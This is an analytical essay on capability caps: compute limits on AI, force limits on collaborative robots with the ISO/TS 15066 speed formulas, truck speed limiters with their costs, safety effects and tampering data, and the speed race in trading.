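Aguirre's limits on computation would be harder to evade with a wrapper, because AI chips could enforce them. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable systems. A study he cites found that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the same were true of the most advanced AI, after five years a fixed limit would allow systems that would have needed almost 100 times as much computation at the start. Aguirre accepts that governments might have to lower the limit or replace it with rules based on risk or capability. But because hardware is also getting faster, even a fixed limit would apply to ever smaller groups of chips, and eventually perhaps to single chips. It would then burden people who have nothing to do with advanced AI.

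## How much work is lost at the cap: force-limited robots

Robot arms allow a fairly direct test of how much a cap reduces output, because engineers can time the same arm on the same task with and without the cap. In one laboratory task, a cap on speed reduced output by 40 percent. A stricter cap, for work in which the robot could trap someone's hand, would probably have eliminated most of the output.

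### From fences to force limits

An ordinary industrial robot is heavy and cannot sense contact. The KUKA Cybertech, for example, weighs about 255 kg. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) explains that without added sensors this robot would not stop after hitting a worker until it had done harm. Factories therefore keep such robots behind fences, with gates that stop the machine when someone opens them. The robot can then run at full speed, but the fence takes up floor space, and the robot does nothing while a person is inside.

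In 2016 the International Organization for Standardization published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a space with people. It covers four arrangements. The robot can stand still while a person is in the shared space, or a person can guide it by hand. The other two are called "speed and separation monitoring" and "power and force limiting". Only power and force limiting allows a robot moving on its own to touch a person.

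The specification sets maximum forces and pressures for each part of the body, based on studies of when contact becomes painful. For the back of the hand, the limit is 280 newtons during the first half second of contact. If the hand is still trapped, the limit then falls to 140 newtons, roughly the weight of a 14 kg object. A moving robot may not touch a person's head. Whoever installs the robot calculates a speed that keeps contact within these limits and sets it in the robot's safety controls, so a worker on the line cannot make the robot run faster.

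### The speed formula

ISO/TS 15066 gives a simple formula for turning a force limit into a speed limit:

v ≤ (Fmax/√k) · √(1/mR + 1/mH)

- v is the speed at which the robot approaches the body part, in meters per second.
- Fmax is the highest permitted force, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of the body part, treated as a spring, in newtons per meter.
- mR is the effective mass of the robot, which the specification takes as half the mass of its moving parts plus the load it carries.
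- mH is the mass of the body part.

The formula assumes that all the impact energy goes into compressing the body part. That energy is μv²/2, where μ is the combined mass 1/(1/mR + 1/mH). The body part is treated as a spring of stiffness k, which stores energy F²/(2k) when it pushes back with force F. Setting the two energies equal and solving for v gives the formula.

Suppose a robot lowers a part onto a table where someone might have a hand. The moving parts of the UR10e, an arm made by the Danish company Universal Robots, have a mass of about 30 kg, so its effective mass is 15 kg when it carries nothing. A hand pressed against the table cannot move away, so engineers treat it as immovable and set 1/mH to zero. With a limit of 140 newtons and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per meter,

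v ≤ (140/√75,000) × √(1/15) ≈ 0.13 m/s.

At that speed the arm needs five seconds to move 65 centimeters. The permitted speed is lower for heavier machines, though it falls only with the square root of the mass. A UR10e carrying its maximum load of 12.5 kg could move at about 0.10 m/s. If the Cybertech's whole weight counted as moving mass, its limit would be below 0.05 m/s.

Whether the robot can trap the hand makes a bigger difference. If the unloaded UR10e hit a 5.3 kg object that was free to move away, the 280-newton limit would apply and the formula would allow about 0.52 m/s. An engineer may therefore be able to run the arm about four times as fast by removing the surface it could pin someone against.

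### What measured collisions allow

The formula uses one effective mass for the whole workspace, although an arm hits harder in some positions. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, drove two robot arms down onto a force gauge padded to imitate the back of a hand and recorded 934 impacts. At the same speed, the force varied by more than 100 percent across the workspace. It was generally lower when the arm was stretched farther from its base or raised higher above it.

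At a point 0.8 m out and 0.4 m up, the UR10e could move at 0.16 m/s without exceeding 140 newtons, slightly faster than the 0.13 m/s from the formula. The researchers found that this arm bounced back after each impact and so never trapped the gauge. They argue that the 280-newton limit should therefore apply to it, which would allow 0.36 m/s, almost three times the formula's original figure. Most of that gain comes from the higher force limit, since the formula gives 0.26 m/s at 280 newtons. Measuring the force instead of calculating it raised the allowed speed by just under 40 percent.

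The second arm, a KUKA LBR iiwa, did not bounce clear, so the stricter limit still applied. Its safe speed rose only from 0.16 to 0.20 m/s.

Measurement can also show that a robot should go slower. Svarny and colleagues fitted an equation to their data that predicts force from speed, distance and height. For a UR10e moving at 0.26 m/s, low down and close to its base, their equation gives about 480 newtons, but the formula predicts 280. The formula therefore wastes output in some places and permits dangerous impacts in others. The researchers recommend measuring each installation, since their results cover only downward impacts by two unloaded arms.

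Padding can recover more of the lost speed. In the 2022 study, Svarny and colleagues recorded 2,250 collisions with and without Airskin, a cover of air-filled pads that detect contact. Two of the authors worked for the company that makes it. The pads absorb some of the energy that would otherwise go into the hand. If a pad has stiffness ks and can be squeezed by a distance ds, the permitted speed becomes

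v ≤ √(Fmax²/(kμ) + ds²ks/μ).

A pad with a stiffness of 3,000 newtons per meter that compresses by 16 millimeters doubles the UR10e's speed limit where it could trap a hand, from 0.13 to 0.26 m/s.

The pads can also trigger a stop. When the researchers connected them to the UR10e's emergency stop, the measured safe speed rose to between 0.45 and 0.5 m/s. With the gentler stop that the manufacturer recommends, it was 0.2 to 0.4 m/s. The researchers suggest using the emergency stop where collisions are rare.

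The skin matters most for the Cybertech. When the gauge was free to move away, the force from this heavy robot stayed below 280 newtons at the speeds tested, with or without pads. When the gauge was fixed in place, the force could exceed 500 newtons at speeds above 0.30 m/s, even with pads. The researchers conclude that such a robot needs a contact-sensing device if there is any risk of trapping a person, even at low speed.

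### Slowing down only when someone is near

A robot's permitted speed does not show how much work it gets done. In *Safe physical HRI* (Svarny, Tesar and colleagues, 2019), a KUKA LBR iiwa picked up and placed objects while a person regularly reached in to replace one of them. The arm's full speed was up to 1 m/s, and its reduced speed was 0.42 m/s, a little below the 0.50 m/s that the formula allows for a blow to the chest.

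A depth camera tracked the person's head, arms and upper body. To stop from full speed before contact, the robot had to start braking when the person was 1.17 m away. Of that distance, 0.85 m allowed for the person walking toward the robot during the half second or so it needed to react and stop, and the rest allowed for the robot's own movement. Slowing the robot could therefore shrink the distance but not eliminate it.

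The best regime combined the two main methods. The robot ran at full speed until some part of the person came near, then slowed to 0.42 m/s, and stopped only if the person's head came too close. *Humanoid robots* (Hoffmann, 2024), a set of lecture slides by one of the researchers, gives the task times. The last column converts them into the share of output lost.

| Regime | Task time | Output lost |
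|---|---|---|
| Full speed with nobody in the way | 154 s | None |
| Full speed, slowing near people | 228 s | 32% |
| Power and force limiting | 256 s | 40% |
| Speed and separation monitoring | 257 s | 40% |
| Stopping when a person enters a zone around the robot | 267 s | 42% |

Hoffmann says the combination was fastest because the robot had to brake only to its reduced speed and kept working while the person was there.

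None of the regimes lost most of the output, even though the reduced speed was less than half of full speed. The comparison with full speed also overstates the loss, because a fenced robot would have to stop each time someone reached into its workspace. The regime closest to this in the experiment stops the robot when a person enters a zone. For this task, letting the robot continue slowly near people produced more than stopping it did, by 4 percent under power and force limiting and 17 percent under the combined regime.

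The result depends on how often people come near the robot. If someone entered once an hour, a robot that stopped for them would lose very little work, while one that always moved slowly would lose just as much as before. *Combining Speed and Separation Monitoring with Power and Force Limiting* (Lucci, Lacevic and colleagues) therefore recommends separation monitoring for occasional visits and force limiting where people spend a lot of time near the robot.

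The reduced speed in the experiment was also too high for some tasks. It was suitable where the arm might hit a chest that can move away, but the speed-limit formula allows this arm only 0.16 m/s where it could trap a hand. We can use the earlier formula for a robot's work cycle to estimate how much the stricter cap would have reduced output. If cutting the speed from 1 to 0.42 m/s reduced output by 40 percent, movement must have taken up about 48 percent of the task time at full speed. With that share, lower speeds would have had the following effects.

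| Speed of the KUKA arm | Basis for the speed | Estimated output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 m/s | Chest free to move away | 40% (measured) |
| 0.35 m/s | Trapped hand, pads that trigger a stop | 47% |
| 0.30 m/s | Trapped hand, padding only | 53% |
| 0.20 m/s | Trapped hand, no pads, measured forces | 66% |
| 0.16 m/s | Trapped hand, formula | 72% |

These rough estimates assume that the arm always moves at the permitted speed and that nothing else about the task changes. An installer who slowed the arm only for the last few centimeters above the table would lose much less output. But the estimates suggest that the same arm on the same task could lose well under half of its output or nearly three quarters, depending on whether it could trap a hand and what padding it has.

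The experiment used only a few fixed speeds. Lucci and colleagues instead adjust the speed continuously as the distance changes. Separation monitoring requires the robot to be able to stop before contact, so its speed may not exceed d/Ts, where d is the distance to the person and Ts is the time it needs to stop. If light contact is acceptable, the robot only has to slow to the force-limited speed by the time it arrives. For a trapped body part, the combined limit is

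v ≤ d/Ts + (Fmax/√k) · √(1/mR).

If a robot has an effective mass of 14 kg and takes half a second to stop, the last term is about 0.23 m/s for a person's upper arm. At a distance of 10 cm, separation monitoring alone would allow 0.20 m/s and the combination 0.43 m/s. At 40 cm the speeds are 0.80 and 1.03 m/s, so the combination's relative advantage is largest at close range.

In their tests, the combined method let the robot approach a person 20 percent faster on average than separation monitoring did, and 460 percent faster than force limiting did. The second figure is a poor guide to real factories. The test robot, ABB's two-armed YuMi, already met the force limits at full speed, so the researchers cut the limits to a tenth of their normal values so that they would slow it down. They also measured only how fast the robot moved toward the person, not how much work it finished.

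The YuMi shows that a manufacturer can avoid a binding cap by building a gentler machine. But Svarny and colleagues note that robots designed for safe contact are limited in payload, speed and precision, and comparing capped and uncapped speeds doesn't measure those limits. The cap does bind on other collaborative arms. Lucci and colleagues report that the UR5, a smaller relative of the UR10e, meets the force limits below 0.25 m/s but can reach 1 m/s.

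### Who buys capped robots

Manufacturers sell robot arms designed to limit their power and force as collaborative robots, or cobots. According to the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body, cobots made up 4.8 percent of the roughly 373,000 industrial robots installed in 2019 and 10.5 percent of the roughly 541,000 installed in 2023. Yearly cobot installations roughly tripled, from about 18,000 to about 57,000, but about nine in ten industrial robots installed in 2023 were still conventional.

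This share is a poor measure of how much value the cap destroys. Many factories need to lift parts that are too heavy for any cobot, so they would buy conventional robots even if cobots had no speed limit. The Cybertech can carry 20 kg and reach 1.8 m, compared with 7 kg and 0.8 m for the KUKA LBR iiwa. Still, if most factories valued running without a fence more than speed and strength, cobots would presumably have a larger share.

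Cheon, Schneiders and Skov (2022) report in *Working with Bounded Collaboration* that cobots appeal particularly to small and medium-sized companies. They studied 115 accounts of companies using robots from two Danish manufacturers, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots, and interviewed 14 people who made, sold or used cobots. The companies were in 29 countries, had from a handful to more than 1,000 employees, and used the robots for jobs such as assembly, welding and moving materials. The manufacturers published the accounts as marketing, so the accounts describe successes and mostly quote managers.

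*Výkon nebo bezpečnost* ("Performance or safety"), a talk by Švarný (2022), one of the Prague researchers, includes a supplier's comparison of conventional robots and cobots. According to the supplier, conventional robots suit large batches of the same product, require a large investment and take a long time to pay for themselves. Cobots suit small batches that change often, are easier to install and pay for themselves sooner. A company that makes fifty of one part and then fifty of another may care more about how long the robot takes to set up than about how fast its arm moves.

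Working without a fence also has benefits that a robot's speed doesn't measure. One company in the study by Cheon and colleagues freed space in its machine shop by removing a safety barrier. Engineers at another took a cobot to a park to draw portraits, and said a traditional robot would have needed a forklift and a safety cage. These benefits offset part of the loss from the cap, but we can't tell how much from marketing material.

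### Fences around fenceless robots

Some companies buy a cobot and then install equipment that lets it run faster. At one company in the study, scanners monitor a striped area of the floor, and the robot runs below its usual speed only while an employee is inside that area. A manager at another company said it got "the best of both worlds" by putting its cobots behind lightweight plexiglass guards and light curtains, which detect anyone reaching through. Those robots run at maximum speed until someone opens a door or reaches in.

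These workarounds amount to speed and separation monitoring. They recover output when nobody is near, but they require some of the space and equipment that a fenceless robot was meant to save.

Even where there is no barrier, people and cobots seldom work closely together. *Collaborative or Simply Uncaged?* (2020) reports interviews with nine manufacturing experts, who described most uses as simple interactions such as pressing start and stop buttons. Companies rarely moved the robots from job to job, and the experts thought doing more with them required traditional robotics skills. Cheon and colleagues found that hands-on collaboration was rare and that most companies had not bought cobots mainly for it. At a Danish metalworking company, a worker starts the welding cobot and then leaves the cabin until it finishes, which keeps him away from the fumes.

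The interviews are few, but they weaken any argument about the cap that relies on cobot sales. A company may buy a cobot because it is cheap and easy to program, then keep people away from it. That purchase doesn't show that the company thinks slow movement beside people is worth the lost output. It also doesn't show that the cap greatly reduces the company's output, since the robot may rarely have to run under it. Švarný ended his talk by calling cobots a good idea that is still looking for its place.

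### The 2025 standard

In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization revised ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. The new version includes the force and pressure limits from ISO/TS 15066. The term "collaborative" now describes an application instead of a robot. An application covers the arm, its tool, the part it handles, the task and the surroundings.

The change fits the evidence from the collision tests. A light arm holding a sharp blade can injure someone at a speed that would be harmless with a padded gripper. A heavy conventional robot may be able to work near people if it has a skin that detects contact and its task leaves no place where it could trap them. The change also means that the work lost to the cap can vary for the same robot model. A company that fits a new tool or moves the arm to another table may have to slow it down, or may be able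 to speed it up.

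## Who pays for the cap and who evades it: speed limiters on vehicles

Speed limiters cost the trucking industry as a whole very little, and may save it money, because slower trucks burn less fuel. The cost falls mainly on drivers who earn by the mile and on small operators with long routes. Some of them say they would avoid places that require a limiter, and others tamper with the device.

### How a limiter works and where the law requires one

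A speed limiter uses a modern truck's engine computer to hold back the fuel needed to go faster than a set speed. It doesn't apply the brakes, so the truck can still exceed that speed downhill. According to Transport Canada's *Assessment of a Heavy Truck Speed Limiter Requirement in Canada*, limiters have been standard equipment on most heavy trucks since the mid-1990s. The owner only has to activate the limiter with the manufacturer's software and a password, so this cap costs almost nothing to install, unlike the padding and scanners on a robot.

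| Place | Highest permitted setting | Date of the law |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 100 km/h | 1990 |
| European Union | 90 km/h | 1992 |
| Ontario and Quebec | 105 km/h | 2009 |
| British Columbia | 105 km/h | 2024 |

These laws cover trucks above about 12 tonnes, and in 2002 the European Union extended its law to trucks above 3.5 tonnes. British Columbia's law is the newest of the four, according to the trade-press article *What cancellation of U.S. speed limiter proposal means for your cross-border fleet*. The United States has no national requirement.

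### Time against fuel

A 500 km trip takes a truck 4.35 hours at a steady 115 km/h and 4.76 hours if it is capped at 105 km/h, so the cap adds about 25 minutes. The truck covers 8.7 percent less distance in each hour of driving, which is the gross loss if the driver would otherwise have held 115 km/h all the way. As with the robot's work cycle, the loss is a smaller share of the whole working day, which includes loading and waiting.

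The fuel saving comes mostly from lower air resistance. The energy a truck needs to overcome air resistance over a kilometer rises with the square of its speed, so at 115 km/h it needs (115/105)² ≈ 1.20 times as much as at 105. Suppose the truck burns 35 liters per 100 km at 105 km/h and uses half of that to overcome air resistance. At 115 km/h it would burn an extra 3.5 liters per 100 km, or about 17.5 liters for the trip.

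Transport Canada's estimates imply a diesel price of about 88 Canadian cents a liter, so the extra fuel costs about $15. Driving faster pays only if the 0.41 hours it saves are worth more than that, or about $37 an hour. If diesel costs $1.50 a liter, the threshold rises to about $63. Extra wear on tires, brakes and the engine raises it further. A company with an urgent load might still gain from the higher speed, but on an ordinary trip the time saved is worth about as much as the extra fuel.

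Consultants concluded in a fuller costing for Transport Canada that driving above 105 km/h added more in fuel and other operating costs than it gained in productivity. A separate study for the department estimated that a national cap at that speed would save 228.6 million liters of diesel a year, worth about $200 million. That volume was 1.4 percent of the diesel Canadian road vehicles used in 2006. The saving is modest because most trucks were already driving within the cap. On highways with limits of 100 or 110 km/h, about 62 percent of heavy trucks traveled at 105 km/h or less, 23 percent at between 105 and 110, and 15 percent at 110 or more.

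Those shares also give a rough estimate of the whole industry's gross loss. If the middle group averaged 107.5 km/h and the fastest group 113, a cap at 105 would reduce the distance trucks cover per hour of highway driving by less than 2 percent. Even if the fastest group averaged 120, the loss would be under 3 percent.

### Who gains and who loses

Many companies had capped their own trucks before any law required it. Transport Canada estimated that at least 60 percent of North American fleets used limiters. Because large fleets were the most likely to use them, that came to about 77 percent of trucks. The average setting was 105 km/h. Two large Canadian carriers told researchers that they had controlled their trucks' speed for at least 20 years and saw no competitive disadvantage.

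These companies pay for the fuel, but their drivers choose the speed, and a driver paid by the mile gains from going faster. A limiter enforces the company's preference more reliably than an instruction to slow down would. In a survey by the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), an American group, 81 percent of drivers said they would rather work for a company without limiters, other things being equal. Most fleet managers replied that other things are rarely equal and that drivers care more about the whole pay package.

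Owner-operators drive their own trucks, pay for their own fuel and keep the income from extra miles. On the figures above, many of them would lose little from a cap on a typical trip. They complain mainly about trips that only just fit into a legal working day. American rules generally let a trucker drive for 11 hours before taking a 10-hour break. A 1,200 km run takes 10.4 hours at 115 km/h but 11.4 hours at 105 km/h. At the lower speed the driver has to take the break before finishing, so an 8.7 percent reduction in speed delays the delivery by about 11 hours.

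Owner-operators told Transport Canada's consultants that a delay like this could cost them a day's pay, because it would also make them late for the next load. The consultants thought such cases were limited. Only a few fleet managers raised the problem, and they called it "manageable" because they could rearrange schedules, which is harder for an owner-operator with one truck.

The campaign for a legal cap came largely from companies that it would barely affect. In late 2005 the Canadian Trucking Alliance asked governments to require a limit of 105 km/h. A year later the American Trucking Associations asked for 68 miles per hour, or about 109 km/h. The consultants observed that both limits seemed to match what large fleets in each country already did. Whatever the associations' motives, a cap at that level would take away an advantage that smaller rivals had on urgent deliveries, though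 some of that advantage benefited only the rivals themselves.

Customers had little at stake, because trucks limited to 105 km/h or less already carried most freight. Other road users may lose some time behind trucks that overtake slowly. A truck that has to gain 80 meters to safely pass another going 1 km/h slower needs almost five minutes and, at 90 km/h, more than 7 kilometers of road. British officials responded to queues behind such trucks by keeping them out of the outside lane on motorways with three or more lanes.

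### Do limiters prevent crashes?

Fewer or milder crashes would reduce the net loss further, but researchers have found it hard to isolate the limiter's effect. In Britain, heavy-truck accidents fell by 26 percent after the law took effect. Transport Canada's *Learning from Others*, a review of British, Swedish and Australian experience, found that nobody in those countries had done a study directly linking limiters to safer roads. Vehicles, roads and enforcement also changed over the same years.

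Ontario provides a better test. *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks* (Plonka, Byrne and colleagues, 2018) compared police reports from the three years before 2009 with reports from the three years after it, leaving out 2009, when the province was phasing in the law. Among drivers whom the police considered at fault in a collision, the study calculated the share at fault for speeding. This measure partly accounts for changes in traffic, since fewer trips should reduce every kind of at-fault collision. The study used drivers of all other vehicles as the comparison group.

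| Drivers at fault for speeding | 2006–2008 | 2010–2012 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trucks, 100 km/h roads | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) | −73% |
| Other vehicles, 100 km/h roads | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) | −30% |
| Large trucks, 80 km/h roads | 29 of 2,118 (1.4%) | 9 of 1,599 (0.6%) | −59% |
| Other vehicles, 80 km/h roads | 1,564 of 57,273 (2.7%) | 1,137 of 47,949 (2.4%) | −13% |

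On the faster roads the share fell by 73 percent for truck drivers and 30 percent for others. The difference is statistically significant, and Plonka and colleagues attribute it to the limiters. But the comparison is valid only if trucks and other vehicles would have followed the same trend without the law. A recession that began between the two periods may have affected freight companies differently from commuters. Police officers who knew that trucks now had limiters may also have become less likely to record speeding as the cause.

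The figures for 80 km/h roads give a stronger reason to doubt the cap's effect. Plonka and colleagues included these roads to check whether truckers made up for lost time by speeding elsewhere, and found no sign of it. A cap at 105 km/h affects few drivers on a road with a limit of 80, yet the truckers' share fell by 59 percent there too. After allowing for the trend among other drivers, the researchers estimated an additional fall for truckers of 61 percent on the faster roads and 53 percent on the slower ones, though the 53 percent figure narrowly missed statistical significance. Something other than the cap, such as stricter enforcement or more careful companies, may therefore explain much of the fall on both kinds of road.

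The numbers are also small. There were 35 fewer truck drivers at fault for speeding on the faster roads over three years, while the total number of truck drivers in collisions there fell by more than 1,000. The law could have made other crashes less severe, but the study didn't measure that.

An American study, *Research on the Safety Impacts of Speed Limiter Device Installations* (Hanowski, Bergoffen and colleagues, 2012), compared companies instead of time periods. The researchers collected records of more than 15,000 crashes from 20 fleets with about 138,000 trucks and identified the crashes that a limiter might have prevented or made less severe. Trucks with active limiters had about half as many of these crashes as trucks without them, a statistically significant difference.

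The limited trucks also had fewer crashes overall, with 11 per 100 trucks a year compared with 16.4 for trucks without limiters, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *New study finds safety benefits of limiting truck speeds*. That difference was not statistically significant. The fleets had chosen whether to use limiters, and a company that uses them may also train its drivers better or replace its brakes sooner. The Ontario researchers point out that Hanowski and colleagues acknowledged this possibility.

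Opponents think a limiter can cause crashes by making trucks slower than the cars around them. OOIDA's *Speed Limiters will negatively impact safety* (2018) argues that crashes involving trucks at high speed are rare, while a cap would increase the number of encounters between trucks and cars. Drivers worry particularly about cars hitting them from behind. Among large trucks in collisions on Ontario's 100 km/h roads, the share struck in the rear rose only slightly, from 10.0 percent before the limiter law to 10.5 percent afterward. For other vehicles the share rose more, from 18.6 to 21.3 percent.

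Still, the opponents' argument may be right for some roads. For Transport Canada, researchers at the University of Waterloo simulated traffic on freeways, ramps and a stretch of highway near Toronto. They calculated how often vehicles came so close together, at such different speeds, that braking might not prevent a collision. The results depended on the traffic and on the setting:

- In light traffic, a limit of 105 km/h made the road safer, especially on straight stretches.
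- A limit of 110 km/h achieved much less, and a limit of 90 achieved the most.
- The benefit shrank as traffic grew heavier and as trucks made up more of it.
- Near the road's full capacity, a limit could make driving more dangerous around ramps, where vehicles merge and change lanes.

In the Toronto case, capping trucks at 105 km/h improved safety in 21 of 30 simulation runs. The simulation did not cover two-lane rural highways, where drivers must use the oncoming lane to overtake. On several such roads in Alberta and Saskatchewan, about 40 percent of truck drivers exceeded 105 km/h. A cap might tempt car drivers behind these trucks into risky overtaking, and Transport Canada said this needed further study.

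### Staying away, resetting and tampering

A trucker can escape a provincial cap by not driving in the province. Transport Canada's consultants interviewed owner-operators about trips from the United States, and 80 percent said they would stop hauling into Ontario or Quebec. They opposed the law and were interviewed before it took effect, so the figure probably overstates how many left. About 30 percent of the heavy trucks in Canada's Atlantic provinces served Ontario or Quebec, and their owners would have lost a large part of their market by staying away.

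Truckers who cross a border can instead change the limiter's setting. The consultants estimated that this took 5 to 10 minutes and required tools costing $1,000 to $2,000. Changing the setting is lawful as long as the truck is limited wherever the law requires it. The owner then loses time to the cap only inside the province, but gets its fuel and safety benefits only there too. *What cancellation of U.S. speed limiter proposal means for your cross-border fleet* describes systems that let a company change the setting remotely as its trucks move between countries. These systems make resetting easier for large companies, although such companies are less likely to want to reset their trucks.

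Tampering is harder to measure. Australian officials estimated around 2008 that 10 to 30 percent of heavy trucks had altered limiters. Swedish data suggested that 40 percent of heavy trucks were speeding, though a truck can speed without an altered limiter. All three countries in Transport Canada's review had too few inspectors.

In Ontario, officers measured trucks' speeds with laser guns for a year from August 2014 and checked the limiter settings of those they stopped. Of 496 speeding trucks from Ontario and Quebec, 48 percent displayed the legal setting of 105 km/h even though they had been going faster, 23 percent displayed a higher setting, and 28 percent gave no reading. Plonka and colleagues treat the first group as cases of deliberate cheating. More than half of the trucks in that group were traveling at 110 to 114 km/h, just below the 115 at which the law presumes that a truck has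 no working limiter. Some of the slower trucks in the group may have exceeded 105 only because they were going downhill.

Since the officers had stopped only speeding trucks, these figures don't show how common tampering is. In a separate check of 1,139 trucks in the winter of 2015–16, 20.5 percent were going faster than 105 km/h, and 105 was the most common speed. Before the law, about 59 percent of trucks at the Ontario sites studied by Transport Canada exceeded 105 km/h. The two surveys used different methods, but the large difference suggests that the cap slowed many drivers despite the tampering. The speeds of large buses, which don't need limiters in Ontario, support this conclusion. Of the 47 buses in the winter check, 92 percent exceeded 105 km/h, and the most common speed was 112.

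Other opponents went to court. Police charged Gene Michaud, an Ontario trucker, in 2009 for having his limiter set at 109.4 km/h. With OOIDA's backing, he argued that the law endangered him and so violated his constitutional right to security of the person. A justice of the peace acquitted him in 2012, but a higher court reversed the decision the next year. Ontario's Court of Appeal upheld the law in 2015, and in 2016 the Supreme Court of Canada declined to hear the case.

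### The failed American mandate

In 2016 NHTSA, which sets US vehicle safety standards, and FMCSA, which regulates US trucking companies, proposed requiring speed limiters on all new heavy trucks and buses. They estimated the effects of three maximum speeds but did not choose one. Their *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2016) gives the yearly figures below, and the fourth column is calculated from them.

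| Maximum speed | Cost of slower travel and deliveries | Fuel and emissions savings | Savings minus cost | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 mph (109 km/h) | $209 million | $376 million | $167 million | 27–96 |
| 65 mph (105 km/h) | $523 million | $848 million | $325 million | 63–214 |
| 60 mph (97 km/h) | $1,561 million | $848 million | −$713 million | 162–498 |

The savings exceed the cost of delay at 68 or 65 mph even if the cap prevents no deaths, but they fall short at 60 mph, where the case for the cap depends on safety. The agencies estimated that preventing deaths, injuries and property damage with a 60 mph cap would be worth $1.8 billion to $5.7 billion a year, enough to outweigh the cost. They also assumed that a limit of 60 would save no more fuel than a limit of 65, because a separate fuel-economy program already took account of limiters set below 65.

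In the table, the gross loss also grows quickly as the cap tightens. Lowering the limit from 68 to 60 mph reduces the top speed by 12 percent but multiplies the cost of delay by more than seven. A lower cap slows the fastest trucks more and also slows trucks that the higher cap would not have affected.

After the proposal stalled, FMCSA announced in 2022 that it would revive a version of it and received 15,638 comments. More than 15,000 opposed it, and about 300 offered some support. Many of the comments came from individual drivers, who stood to bear the cost. The agencies withdrew the proposal on July 24, 2025.

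FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025) gives their reasons, which are mostly about missing evidence. The 2016 estimates covered only how severe crashes would be, not whether a cap would cause or prevent them. Automatic emergency braking might prevent some of the same crashes. The agencies could not predict how a cap would affect drivers' pay, which usually depends on miles driven, and thought that small owner-operators might lose profits. If slower trucks covered less distance in a legal working day, companies might put more trucks on the road, which would cancel some of the fuel savings. The agencies also objected that a national cap would override the laws of states that allow trucks to go faster than 68 mph.

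These are real gaps, and the possible need for more trucks is a serious one. But emergency braking doesn't save fuel, and on the agencies' own figures, fuel savings alone covered the cost of the two milder caps. The agencies did not replace those figures with new ones showing a net loss. They noted that companies could still use limiters voluntarily. Voluntary use preserves most of the fuel savings, since large fleets already limit their trucks' speed, but it leaves out the drivers whom a mandate would have slowed.

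### Cars and e-bikes

Since July 2024, every new car sold in the European Union has had to include intelligent speed assistance. The system finds the local speed limit from road signs or a digital map, then warns the driver or makes the car resist going faster. The driver can override it or switch it off, so it is not a capability cap. Lawmakers have been readier to impose a real cap on repeat offenders, and several American states passed laws in 2025 that require limiters for them, according to *States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026). Employers can also choose speed assistance for their own vehicles. New York City has moved it from trials to regular purchases and retrofits for its municipal fleet, according to *NYC Expands Speed, Pedestrian Safety Tech Across Fleet* (Heavy Duty Trucking, 2026).

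In Europe, the motor on an ordinary e-bike must stop helping at 25 km/h, although the rider may pedal faster. A bike that assists beyond that speed generally falls under the stricter rules for mopeds. The cap slows someone who would otherwise ride at 35 km/h by 29 percent, so a 10 km commute takes 24 minutes instead of 17. That is a much larger loss than a trucker suffers when slowing from 115 to 105 km/h. The rider also saves only a few cents' worth of electricity, and has no employer who pays for the energy and controls the settings. Without the financial incentive that trucking companies often have, a rider in a hurry has little reason to keep the limiter on besides safety and the law.

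## When speed is worth having only against rivals: slowed trading

A truck limited to 105 km/h takes longer to arrive, however fast other trucks go. On stock and options exchanges, by contrast, some firms profit from reacting a few millionths of a second before their rivals, so speed is worth almost nothing to them unless they are faster than those rivals. Some exchanges have slowed fast traders, and other people's trading costs seem to have fallen on two of them. On a third, which let traders pay to skip the delay, costs may have risen for everyone else.

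### How an out-of-date price starts a race

A market maker is a trader who posts standing offers to buy and sell a share and earns the spread, which is the gap between the two prices. Suppose the same share trades on exchanges A and B.

1. On both exchanges, market makers offer to buy at $99.99 and to sell at $100.01.
2. A large buyer on exchange A uses up the offers there. Market makers on A now buy at $100.06 and sell at $100.08.
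3. On exchange B, a market maker's offer to sell 1,000 shares at $100.01 is still standing. Traders call it a stale quote.
4. The market maker sends a message to cancel the offer, while five other fast firms send orders to buy the shares.
5. Exchange B processes messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's order arrives first, that firm pays $100.01 a share, sells on A at $100.06 and makes $50 at the market maker's expense.

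This is latency arbitrage, also known as sniping. All six firms see the same public price at the same moment. If they are equally fast, the market maker cancels in time in only one race in six. The $50 is a transfer between firms, and the price on B would have caught up almost immediately without the race.

### Why faster equipment doesn't end it

Market makers recover their losses from sniping by charging a wider spread. Budish (2023), in *Viewpoint*, describes a model of this that he built with Peter Cramton and John Shim in 2015. In a simplified version, investors make *a* trades an hour, and the share's value jumps by an amount *J*, *b* times an hour. The market maker earns half the spread, *s*/2, on each investor's trade, and a successful sniper makes *J* − *s*/2 on each jump. Sniping opportunities are therefore worth *L* = *b*(*J* − *s*/2) an hour for each share on offer.

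With N equally fast firms, the market maker loses the race with probability (N − 1)/N, and each of the others wins with probability 1/N. A firm will post offers only if this pays as well as sniping:

a · s/2 − L(N − 1)/N = L/N, so a · s/2 = L.

Investors thus pay the whole value of the race through the spread. If they make 100 trades an hour and the price jumps by 10 cents ten times an hour, half the spread is 0.91 cents. At 100 shares a trade, investors pay about $91 an hour. Firms will enter the race until their combined spending on speed equals that sum. If the equipment costs each firm $15 an hour, about six firms will enter.

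The speed of the equipment doesn't appear in the equation. If every firm cuts its reaction time from a millisecond (a thousandth of a second) to a microsecond (a millionth), the prize stays the same, but a firm that didn't upgrade would stop winning it. Budish and his coauthors found this pattern in prices from 2005 to 2011 for two investments that both track the S&P 500 index of American shares. Competition did not eliminate the profit from trading one against the other, and Budish describes that profit as looking like a "constant".

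In 2010 a company called Spread Networks spent $300 million on a cable between New York and Chicago that cut the round trip for data from 16 milliseconds to 13. Faster links soon made the cable obsolete. Frank compared spending on positional goods to an arms race, and this case closely resembles one.

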